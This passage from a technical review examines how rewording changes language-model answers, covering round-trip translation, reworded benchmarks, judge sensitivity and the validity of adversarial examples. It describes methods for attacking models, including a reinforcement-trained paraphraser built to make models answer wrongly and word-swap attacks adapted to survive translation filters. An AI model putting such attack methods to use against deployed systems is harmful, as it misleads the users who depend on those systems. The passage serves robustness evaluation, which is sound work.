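| Automatic rules the experts accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Both together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes to write rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes to judge automatic rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The program had an advantage because it could examine the whole dataset, while the experts had about 15 minutes. But that is a realistic amount of time for a developer to spend, and the accepted rules flipped three to five times as many predictions as the experts' own rules. Adding the experts' rules raised the total by less than two points.

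To repair the models, the researchers took the rules that at least 20 of the experts had accepted (four for picture questions and 16 for film reviews), applied them to the training data and retrained the models. They then tested the models on rule-altered versions of sentences that the models had originally got right. The error rate on these fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for picture questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for film reviews. Error on ordinary validation data rose from 44.4% to 45.7% for picture questions and fell from 22.1% to 21.3% for film reviews, about as much change as retraining with a different random seed would cause.

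This is a larger improvement than Iyyer and colleagues got by retraining on SCPN's paraphrases, but learning a few fixed replacements is an easier problem. The same caveat applies, because the test used the same rules as the training data.

### Missing rewordings and scoring errors

The program's adversaries stay very close to the original sentences. They differed by an average of 6.2 characters on picture questions and 9.0 on film reviews, compared with 18.1 and 43.3 for adversaries written by people. The program changed "kind" to "sort" in "What kind of meat is on the boy's plate?", while a crowd worker changed "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?" and another changed "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point".

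Some of these missing rewordings cause real failures. In 13% of the comparisons on each task, a crowd worker wrote a valid adversary when the best of the program's top five candidates was not valid. Ribeiro and colleagues blame the translation models, which tend to keep the structure of the sentence. They also found the models inaccurate on long texts, so they restricted the method to single sentences.

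The set also contains rewrites that change the meaning. On average, the experts accepted 17.3 of the 20 automatic rules for film reviews but only 8.7 of the 20 for picture questions, even though every rule had passed a filter meant to guarantee 90% equivalence. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in". It produced "What is in the background?", but it also turned "What is on?" (answer: "lights") into "What is in?" Another rejected rule produced "Where is the water bottles". According to Ribeiro and colleagues, the scorer penalises changes of preposition too little and favours common words.

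A later analysis helps explain both kinds of error. In *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) rewrite the round-trip probability, with $y$ running over all possible translations, as

$$P(x'|x) = P(x') \sum_{y} \frac{P(y|x)\,P(y|x')}{P(y)}$$

The sum measures how much the two sentences share translations. The factor $P(x')$ is how common the new sentence is. Ribeiro and colleagues divide by $P(x|x)$, which leaves a factor of $P(x')/P(x)$, so a paraphrase gets a higher score if it is more common than the original.

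A single ambiguous translation can also make the sum large. The Spanish "Irá a la escuela" can mean "He will go to school" or "She will go to school", so a round trip through Spanish may treat the two as paraphrases. Portuguese can drop the pronoun in the same way. French can't, but averaging the two languages would only about halve the probability of the wrong pronoun, leaving the sentence far above a threshold of 0.0008.

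### Better translators and the size of the set

A translator that always returned the original sentence would be useless for making paraphrases. The definition of $U(x)$ shows how quickly the set would shrink as a translator approached this case. Let $p = P(x|x)$. All the other sentences have a total probability of $1-p$, and each must have a probability of at least $0.0008p$ to be included, so $U(x)$ can contain at most $(1-p)/(0.0008p)$ of them. The limit is 11,250 sentences when $p$ is 0.1, 138 when $p$ is 0.9, and one when $p$ is 0.999.

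However, better translation needn't push $p$ towards 1, because a better model could spread its probability over all the good ways to express a sentence. In *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation*, Thompson and Post (2020) used a large multilingual translation model to "translate" English directly into English. Its most probable output was usually a copy or near-copy of the input, but it gave higher probability to both copies and human-written paraphrases than a model trained specifically to paraphrase did. To obtain the good paraphrases ranked below the copy, Thompson and Post penalised the model for reusing word sequences from the input. People then rated its paraphrases 87.5 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, against 81.0 for the specialised model at the same level of word change.

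How the tester draws outputs from the translation model has a large effect on how much the wording changes. Ormazabal and colleagues measured the word overlap between originals and their round trips through French, on a scale where an exact copy scores 100. The most probable outputs scored 51.1, random samples 41.4 and human paraphrases 18.1. Random sampling changed the wording more than choosing the most probable output, but less than human paraphrasing did, and it also lost some meaning.

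Another option is to choose a less similar pivot, the language in the middle of the round trip. For *Multilingual Whispers*, Federmann, Elachqar and Quirk (2019) sent 500 informal sentences from Reddit and company emails through six languages, using human translators, machines, and machines with human editors. They also tried machine translation through two languages in a row. People rated how much of the meaning survived:

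| Pivot | Meaning kept, out of 100 | Average word edits |
|---|---|---|
| French | 71.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 70.9 | 3.8 |
| Russian | 68.7 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 61.6 | 5.7 |
| Japanese | 59.7 | 5.4 |
| Arabic | 58.3 | 5.0 |
| Chinese, then Japanese | 40.6 | 6.4 |

Back-translation generally lost more meaning through the languages where it changed more words. Much of the text contained slang and typos, and machine translation has improved a lot since 2019, so the scores for major languages would probably be higher today.

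Recent results support this only for major languages. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) tested leading open-weight language models on a scale where 80 or more counts as a faithful translation. Round trips through widely used languages scored above 88, while those through languages with little training data scored below 50, so many of the changes made by the latter are errors. The models also reproduced awkward phrasing when told to translate faithfully, which is good for translation but suggests that their paraphrases may not vary much.

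A sentence can come back from back-translation unchanged even if the forward translation was bad. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated machinery manuals, cites early work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back as perfect English.

Two studies compared pivot languages by training detectors of false statements on back-translated text. In *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), French gave the best average, though Chinese and Spanish did better on some tasks. In *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026), Spanish was the best single pivot. With labels for 2% of the data, the detector scored 77.95 with Spanish, 74.08 with French, 73.10 with Chinese and 81.04 with all three. Part of the gain from combining them may come from having more paraphrases, and neither study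 measured the paraphrases' validity directly. The different results for French and Spanish suggest that no single pivot is best for every purpose. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) pooled several languages because one pivot yields too few distinct paraphrases.

Repeating the round trip is another way to change the text more, and one test of reward models translates each input into Spanish and back five times. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate documents back and forth up to 100 times. News articles lost facts roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. By the tenth round trip through Thai, a report about a lorry driver whose load had wrecked a £50,000 car had become one about a bus fined $50,000.

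The effect of extra rounds also depends on how much randomness there is in the model's word choice. With almost no randomness, the French round trips lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stabilised, but at the highest setting tested they kept losing facts. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in repeated rewording. A model that always chose the most probable next word soon fell into a loop, for example between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", while random sampling produced many more distinct sentences. Extra rounds therefore add few new members to the set without randomness, and more false ones with it.

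### Round trips as a filter on attacks

Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so it can also undo an attack. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, took six attacks that fool BERT by swapping words or characters in film reviews. On average, over 66% of the successful examples stopped working after a round trip through at least one of Spanish, German and French. However, an attacker can modify the search to keep only examples that still work after translation through chosen languages. Three of the attacks, modified this way, succeeded 60% to 75% as often as before. One attack, modified to survive two of the languages, also survived the third 67% to 74% of the time, compared with about 51% for the original version. Round-trip translation can also cause a model to make new mistakes, since Ribeiro and colleagues found their adversaries among its outputs.

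## Language models as paraphrasers and the worst of eleven phrasings

SCPN and the early translation systems reworded one sentence at a time. A general-purpose language model can reword a whole request, including its instructions and any text the user has pasted in. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 in this way to build RobustAlpacaEval, a test of how much the quality of a chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the request.

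### Eleven versions of each request

The test starts from TinyAlpacaEval, a short version of a widely used set of user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people then reviewed every paraphrase and revised any that had lost meaning or sounded unnatural. The wording varies a lot, with an average of about 0.72 edits per word needed to turn one version into another.

Many of the requests have no single right answer, so GPT-4 Turbo acted as judge. It compared the tested model's answer with one written by GPT-4 Turbo and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. A score of 50 means that the two are equally good. For each request, Cao and colleagues took the lowest, highest and average score over the eleven versions, and then averaged each of these over all the requests. Four of the seven models they tested scored as follows:

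| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst of 11 | Best of 11 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.46 | 19.96 | 5.44 | 39.88 | 12.86 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.61 | 19.52 | 5.42 | 43.54 | 13.32 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.57 | 31.04 | 8.73 | 62.38 | 19.07 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.23 | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 15.61 |

Llama-2-70B-chat looks slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo on its best phrasings but far worse on its worst ones. In one published example, Llama-2-7B-chat had to decide whether an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam. It answered yes to the original wording and scored 99 out of 100, but answered no to a paraphrase and scored 0.05.

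The figure of 9.38 uses the lowest score for each request. The phrasing that produces that score varies from request to request, so a user would get 9.38 by happening to choose the worst phrasing every time.

All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Among the Llama-2 models, the larger ones had better average scores but also larger standard deviations. This may only be because a model that nearly always loses to GPT-4 Turbo scores close to zero, so its score has little room to vary.

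### The gap that chance would produce

The 45-point gap between the best and worst of the eleven scores is close to what we would expect from their standard deviation. For eleven independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is about 3.2 standard deviations, or about 50 points when the standard deviation is 15.61. The measured gap is a little smaller, probably because the scores can't go below 0 or above 100. In all seven models it is between 2.7 and 2.9 standard deviations, so reporting the gap alongside the standard deviation adds almost no information.

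Cao and colleagues also report the average gap for smaller numbers of phrasings, which allows a closer check. The last column of this table takes the gap for two phrasings and works out what normal draws with the same spread would give for larger numbers:

| Phrasings | Measured gap, Llama-2-70B-chat | Gap expected from normal draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.33 | 16.33 |
| 5 | 33.60 | 33.7 |
| 8 | 40.99 | 41.2 |
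| 11 | 45.48 | 45.9 |

The match is very close, and it also undermines the claim that the best and worst scores converge quickly as the number of paraphrases grows. The gap between the highest and lowest normal draws keeps widening slowly as draws are added, reaching about five standard deviations on average for 100 draws. With scores limited to between 0 and 100, the gap must level off eventually, but the eleventh phrasing still added 1.3 points.

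The calculation works the same way whatever makes the scores vary. They may vary because of the wording, because decoding (the process by which a model picks each next word) often involves some randomness, or because the judge may score the same answer differently on another occasion. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so disagreement after a rewording combines the effect of the new wording with the judge's own inconsistency.

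Repeating one phrasing eleven times would show how much scores vary when the wording stays the same. The variances of independent sources add, so if the repeated scores had a standard deviation of 12, wording would account for a standard deviation of $\sqrt{15.61^2 - 12^2}$, or about 10. If the repeats had a standard deviation of 15, wording would account for only about 4. Cao and colleagues report no such repeats and no error bars, so their figures don't show how much of the 45 points is due to wording. A user gets the bad answer either way, but if noise is the cause, sending the same request again would help as much as rewording it.

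### Trying to predict the worst phrasing

Cao and colleagues found little sign that the same phrasings are bad for several models, as we would expect if some phrasings were bad in themselves. The three Llama models had the same worst phrasing for about 2% of the requests, and the two Gemma models did for 13%. If each model's worst phrasing were picked at random from the eleven, the figures would be about 1% and 9%.

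They also measured how well the models agreed on the full ranking of the eleven phrasings, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.44 for the three Llama models, 0.55 for the two Gemma models and 0.24 for all seven models. Random rankings would average 0.33, 0.5 and 0.14 respectively. Converted into an average correlation between pairs of models, which would average zero for random rankings, the results are 0.16, 0.10 and 0.11. The models therefore probably share some weak preferences between phrasings.

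Cao and colleagues conclude that the worst phrasing is specific to each model. That may be true, but if the lowest of eleven scores is mostly due to chance, the worst phrasing would also differ between two runs of the same model.

They then tried to predict the worst phrasing for a given model. None of these methods worked well:

- **Perplexity**, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text. Less probable phrasings scored higher about as often as they scored lower.
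- **Hidden states**, the vectors the model computes while reading. A small network trained on them to pick the better of two phrasings was right about half the time.
- **Asking the model.** Llama-2-70B-chat picked the better phrasing in 53% of all pairs, and in 59% of pairs made up of the best and the worst. The smaller models and ChatGPT stayed at or near 50%.

One would expect this if most of the differences were noise, but it would also happen if wording mattered in ways too complicated for these methods. Repeats would have distinguished the two explanations, but they are missing.

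Voting, one method for improving the worst score, averages the model's next-word probabilities over all eleven phrasings and produces a single answer. It raised the worst score of Llama-2-70B-chat from 9.38 to 31.36. But with only one answer per request, the worst, best and average scores are the same, so the fair comparison is with the old average of 29.18, a gain of about two points. For Llama-2-13B-chat, voting scored nearly seven points below the old average. Letting the model rewrite the request first was much worse, and cut the 70B model's average to 15.65. Training the model to give consistent answers slightly lowered both its worst and average scores.

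### Newer models on reworded benchmarks

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) removes much of the judging noise by using questions with a known answer, and removes the randomness in decoding by always taking the model's most probable answer. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and 34 models answered every version.

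On average, the models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy usually fell too. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on paraphrases than on the original questions. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. Someone who only wants to know which model is better can therefore mostly rely on the original wording.

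Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores on each benchmark, all close to 25%, which is what a model gets by always choosing the same option. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent but useless, so including these six in the average makes the others look more stable than they are.

The paraphrases are a bigger worry. Lunardi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment in a natural way, but in HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, the task is to choose the continuation that fits an unfinished description. Completing the description could change the correct answer. They did not check the paraphrases by hand. They argued that the paraphrases were sound partly because each additional one produced more distinct answers, but bad paraphrases would also have this effect.

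In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on several versions of each prompt. On a sentiment task, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy ranged from 2.8 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-3B to 91.6 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Size didn't predict the gap on any of the five benchmarks. These gaps reflect more than sensitivity to paraphrase, because one version of the prompt added three worked examples and another left out the instruction.

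Training on a specialist subject doesn't seem to help reliably either. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) tested medical language models on reworded prompts that had passed automatic filters and an audit by a clinical expert. Stability varied widely between models, and those specialised in medicine had no consistent advantage.

### Right answers that the scorer marks wrong

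A gap of 91.6 points on a two-way sentiment task is suspicious, because it means that the model's worst accuracy was at most 8.4%, while random guessing would give about 50%. This model was trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, and the scorer probably couldn't find the answer in the text.

Karmakar and Chatterjee show this kind of failure on another benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Five models averaged 79.6% across the ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked them to think step by step, their average fell to 14.2%, almost entirely because the scorer checked mainly the first character and the models began with words such as "Let" or "Looking". Searching the same outputs for the final answer raised the average to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each output and having the model supply one letter raised it to 80.8%.

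Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts has this origin. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The alternative uses a language-model judge to decide whether the model's written answer matches the correct one.

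With conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates was 0.30 with conventional scoring and 0.92 with the judge. On a mathematics benchmark, whose conventional scorer already recognises equivalent expressions, the two methods gave nearly the same results. So the problem is crude scoring, which a good parser can avoid without a judge.

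This is convincing about average accuracy but much less so about individual answers. In the same study, people checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of stability, but for the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that share was 48%. The study's templates also changed only the instructions and answer format around the question, while the other studies reworded the question itself.

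Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested the effect of question wording after removing most of the known artefacts. They used deterministic decoding, and for factual questions they accepted a label only if at least three of four judges agreed on it. A language-model judge and a second model had to accept each paraphrase as equivalent. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy usually changed by less than five points.

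Individual answers changed far more than overall accuracy did. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 37.4% on average over all wordings. For 30% of the questions, though, its answers fell into more than one of three categories (right, wrong and declined). The clearest example is the small model Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 16.9% both with the original wording and when each question was scored by its majority result across all wordings, but the original and majority results differed for 23% of the questions. Accuracy stayed the same because rewording spoiled about as many correct answers as it fixed wrong ones.

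These results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, who argue mainly from averages. The average is what matters for a leaderboard, but the 30% matters more to a user with one question.

Some of the instability must still come from bad paraphrases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, human annotators disagreed with the filter on 7.6% of the pairs they checked. With about eight paraphrases per question, evenly spread errors would give about half of the questions at least one bad paraphrase. GPT-4.1 gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on only 15% of the questions. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1's original and majority results differed fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For Llama-3 8B it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Bad paraphrases seem to explain a larger share of strong models' failures,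 because strong models have fewer real failures.

Larger models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering. Faghih and colleagues also had models write their own paraphrases before answering, and count this as an improvement for six of seven models. But the paraphrasing mostly made GPT-3.5 decline fewer questions. Its right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

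### Judges that depend on their own wording

Replacing a parser with a language-model judge introduces another prompt, whose wording may also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording a judge's instructions, with no intended change in meaning, can systematically change its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges two versions of the same instructions and had them compare pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times per question. The majority verdict was the same under both versions for eight questions with GPT-4o-mini and for seven with GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions is a very small sample, and the second version also asked the judge to work step by step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

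The problem is probably small when the judge only compares an answer with a known correct one. In Hua and colleagues' study, the kappa for agreement between the judge and people was 0.92, but 0.67 for questions about stories. RobustAlpacaEval is more exposed to the problem because its judge decides which of two open-ended answers is better.

### Models of late 2026

There is little evidence on the newest models, and it comes mostly from side checks in papers about other subjects. *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, a study of model decisions, found no reliable shift over 262 rewritten prompts. It is one of the better studies because it ran each paraphrase four times, though its main result is still an average.

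*AlienBench* (2026) had models describe a creature from another planet and scored how novel the descriptions were. Across six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Some of this variation is chance, because there were ten responses per rewording. The rewordings also replaced "creature" with words such as "organism", which might well lead a human writer to describe a different animal. The experiment shows that wording affects what these models write, but not that it causes errors, since there is no correct description.

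*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested four versions of a prompt that asked GPT-5.5 questions about videos of people working near robots. Accuracy varied by 9.1 points on one task and 1.7 on the other. On the first task, shuffling the answer letters raised accuracy by 3.3 points, and asking for the answer alone lowered it by 5.8. The actual paraphrase fell between these two. With 120 clips per task, the test could detect only differences of about five points or more.

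### A paraphraser trained to cause failures

All the paraphrasers so far were fixed before the test began. A fixed paraphraser finds a failure only if it happens to write a wording that triggers it, and a few attempts can easily miss a rare failure. Yu and colleagues instead trained a paraphraser, Hallucination-R1, to generate wordings that make a model fail. The GPT-5 result at the start of the report came from this system.

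They started from the small model Qwen2.5-3B and had a second copy of it answer the questions. The training data consisted of about 7,000 factual questions that this copy had answered correctly in their original wording. Training used reinforcement learning, in which the paraphraser writes a group of rewordings, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned more. It had two stages:

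1. The paraphraser learns to keep the meaning while varying the wording. A rewording earns nothing if DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, finds that its meaning has changed. Otherwise it earns 1, plus a bonus $D$ between 0 and 1 for differing from the others in its group.
2. The paraphraser learns to cause errors. The second model answers the reworded question, and DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the correct one. The reward is now

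$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + D + H & \text{if the meaning is kept and the answer is not correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$H$ is 2 for a wrong answer and 1 for a near miss, such as an answer that is too general. The judge is essential because, without it, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to ask a different question.

The next table compares paraphrasers on the 323 TruthfulQA questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. A failure counts only if the judge accepts the rewording.

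| Paraphraser | Broken by one rewording | Broken by at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no extra training | 30.3% | 72.1% |
| After the first stage | 38.7% | 75.9% |
| Hallucination-R1 | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no extra training | 41.8% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no extra training | 50.8% | 84.5% |

Training clearly improved the small model, but DeepSeek-V3 did about as well without that training. It broke more questions than the trained model with one rewording per question and only four fewer with five, and the judge accepted more of its rewordings. All the paraphrasers received the same prompt, which asks for confusing styles such as double negatives and archaic language. A tester with access to a strong model might therefore get most of the benefit of training by prompting it for difficult paraphrases. Few users would choose such wordings, so these break rates are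 weak evidence of how often ordinary rephrasing causes errors.

The trained paraphraser also worked on models it had not been trained against, but less well on strong ones. On SimpleQuestions, five attempts turned 86.7% of Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 51.4% of DeepSeek-V3's and 26.0% of GPT-5's. For a smaller version of the paraphraser with 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 71.4%, 46.4% and 25.3%. The larger version was about 15 points better against Qwen2.5-3B, the model it had been trained against, but less than one point better against GPT-5.

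The very high rates for small models partly reflect how the test selects questions. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 21% of the SimpleQuestions items correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which can easily become wrong after rewording. The test never counts wrong answers that become right. On PopQA, another of the three datasets, the scorer required an exact match with the correct answer, so the scoring objection applies there too.

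The main doubt about GPT-5's result is whether the judge accepted rewordings that changed the meaning. People accepted 83% of the first rewordings in a sample of 100 questions, while the judge accepted 87% on the full set. If one in twenty accepted rewordings had changed the meaning, about 23% of questions would have at least one such rewording among five. Not all of these would lead to a wrong answer, so GPT-5's break rate of 26% is probably not mostly due to judge error. But such errors could make it several points too high, though they would make little difference to a break rate of 87%.

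Yu and colleagues also used the paraphrases as training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Hallucination-R1's rewordings of SimpleQuestions and tested it on those and on rewordings by other models. When tested on eight DeepSeek-V3 paraphrases per question, the share of questions the model got right in every accepted wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%. The share it got right in at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%, so the model became more consistent without being able to recall more facts. On PopQA, which supplied no training questions, the share right in every accepted wording rose from 6.1% to 10.6%. There was no comparison model fine-tuned on the original wordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the paraphrases and how much from practice at answering short factual questions.

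## How many generated adversarial examples keep their meaning

A break rate counts every changed answer as a failure, even when the rewording changed the question's meaning and the model was right to change its answer. Separating these false failures from real ones requires human readers, and in 2021 one group of researchers did this for a range of attacks in a single study.

### Adversarial GLUE

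*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Three rewrote sentences. SCPN paraphrased them with its ten most common templates, T3 altered a network's internal representation of the sentence and turned the result back into text, and AdvFever applied 23 handwritten rules. Five others swapped or misspelled words. The remaining six added distracting text or used human-written examples, and the researchers accepted these without further checks.

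The attacks targeted three models from the BERT family. The outputs of the first eight attacks then went through three filters:

1. An example had to fool all three models, including the two it wasn't written for.
2. A word-level example could change at most 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, the researchers kept the examples with the highest embedding similarity to the original.
3. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original one.

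The table gives the share of successful attacks that the filters discarded, and the human accuracy on those that survived:

| Task | SCPN: discarded | SCPN: human accuracy | T3: discarded | T3: human accuracy | AdvFever: discarded | AdvFever: human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.5% | 85% | 89.3% | 78% | 60.0% | 50% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 92.3% | 91% | 96.3% | 84% | 86.6% | 83% |
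| Entailment (RTE) | 90.6% | 91% | 92.3% | 89% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 94.2% | 92% | 92.2% | 89% | 100% | – |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 96.6% | 100% | 97.0% | 89% | 100% | – |

AdvFever's figures mean little, because it caused errors on only 0.3% to 6.6% of the examples the models had classified correctly. The human accuracy column is also less informative than it appears. It measures how often one randomly chosen worker agreed with the majority, but the third filter had already removed every example on which fewer than four of five workers agreed. That filter alone makes the expected figure at least 80%.

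According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. That figure overstates the problem. In Wang and colleagues' results for the word-level attacks, the two automatic filters made most of the removals, discarding between 77% and 85% of all successful attacks on average, depending on the task. Many of those examples were removed because they failed to fool a second model, which is not evidence that their meaning had changed.

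Of the word-level examples that workers voted on, 53% to 71% failed. Workers agreed on a different label for 18% to 31% and couldn't agree on a label for another 32% to 52%. So a majority were unusable, but far fewer than 90%. SCPN has no such breakdown, and its 90% can't be read as the share of invalid paraphrases either.

### Why failures contain so many invalid rewrites

The crowd workers saw only examples that had fooled the models, and invalid rewrites are much more common among such examples than in the generator's full output.

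Suppose a generator writes 10,000 rewrites and 5% of them change the correct label. The model correctly gives a different label from the original on all 500 of these. It also makes real errors on 2% of the 9,500 valid rewrites, which is 190. The test counts both groups as failures, for a total of 690. Only 28% of these failures come from valid rewrites, although 95% of all the rewrites are valid.

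Now suppose a better model fails on only 0.2% of valid rewrites. It makes 19 real errors, but the 500 invalid failures remain, and they now make up 96% of the total. In general, if a share $c$ of the rewrites change the label and the model fails on a share $f$ of the valid ones,

$$\text{invalid share of failures} = \frac{c}{c + (1-c)f}$$

The better model is ten times as robust, but its apparent failure rate is only 1.7 percentage points lower (5.2% compared with 6.9%). Unfiltered tests therefore become less reliable as models improve.

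A decent filter only partly solves this. If it caught nine in ten of the label-changing rewrites and wrongly rejected one in ten of the valid ones, the better model would still have 50 invalid failures and about 17 real ones, so three quarters of its apparent failures would be invalid.

The calculation assumes that the model changes its prediction whenever a paraphrase changes the correct label. If the first model did so in only half of these cases, the invalid share would be 57%. The result also depends on real failures being rare. SCPN's validity among sentiment failures was as high as 77% partly because the 2018 classifier failed on so many valid paraphrases.

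People who set out to fool a model also write invalid examples. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants substituted words in a text to change a sentiment classifier's prediction. They succeeded about half the time, but a second group of people judged that only 58% of the successful examples kept the original sentiment.

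The remedy that takes the least work is to have people check only the apparent failures, which in the example means reading 519 rewrites instead of 10,000. This would correct the failure count but miss cases where the rewording changed the right answer and the model kept the old one. Testing for those cases requires a separate set of questions deliberately changed to have different right answers.

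### Similarity scores

Most of the word-swapping attacks relied on an automatic similarity score, usually a comparison of sentence embeddings, which is fast enough to run on every candidate. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, explain why this score can miss a reversal of meaning. The embedding models learn mainly by predicting words from their context, and "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts, so "This movie is so good" can end up close to "This movie is so bad". Herel and colleagues asked people to rate the outputs of two such attacks and concluded that up to 70% of the examples should be discarded.

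Their own score averages the internal vectors of seven classifiers trained on labelled data, including sentiment and entailment. Using it produced 1.2 to 5.1 times as many successful attacks that people accepted. It probably works best for distinctions labelled in the seven datasets, and there is no obvious reason it would detect a wrong name or date.

The other option is to raise the threshold. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tried this on TextFooler, a synonym-swapping attack. In one example, TextFooler changed a review's description of the filmmakers from "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When the researchers raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under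 20%.

People did rate the remaining examples as better at preserving meaning. But the paper's own example of a successful attack changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", the sort of edit that gets through when the score is strict. The classifier's failure on it is real, but a test made up of such edits shows little about how the model handles a sentence that someone has rephrased. We also can't tell from the fall from 80% to 20% how many of the rejected examples were bad and how many were good ones with less familiar wording.

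Scores that don't use embeddings also misjudge some changes. The translation score, for example, penalised changed prepositions too little. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding that automatic measures aligned poorly with human judgement of adversarial examples. In the 2024 study, two linguists compared the outputs instead.

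### Human votes

Researchers check the other filters against human judgement, but the result depends on the question people are asked. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, asked people whether each altered text was similar to the original (scored 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for an entailment task.

Morris and colleagues thought this question was too lenient, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, below the 4 that means "agree". The two studies used partly different texts and models, so the question's wording may not explain all of the difference between their results.

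Asking for a label, as AdvGLUE did, is more lenient still, because a rewrite can lose details and keep its label.

Even requiring four votes out of five doesn't catch every change in meaning. One of AdvGLUE's published SCPN examples comes from the duplicate-question task. The first question asked whether one can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and the second asked the same about 24, so the correct label was "not equivalent". SCPN turned the first question into "You can learn MMA at 24?" The model then labeled the pair equivalent, which the benchmark counts as an error, though most readers would probably agree with the model. In another published example, a word-swapping attack replaced "influenced" with "infected" in a question about who has influenced your life. The second question asks who has had the greatest influence on your life, and the benchmark still labels the pair as duplicates.

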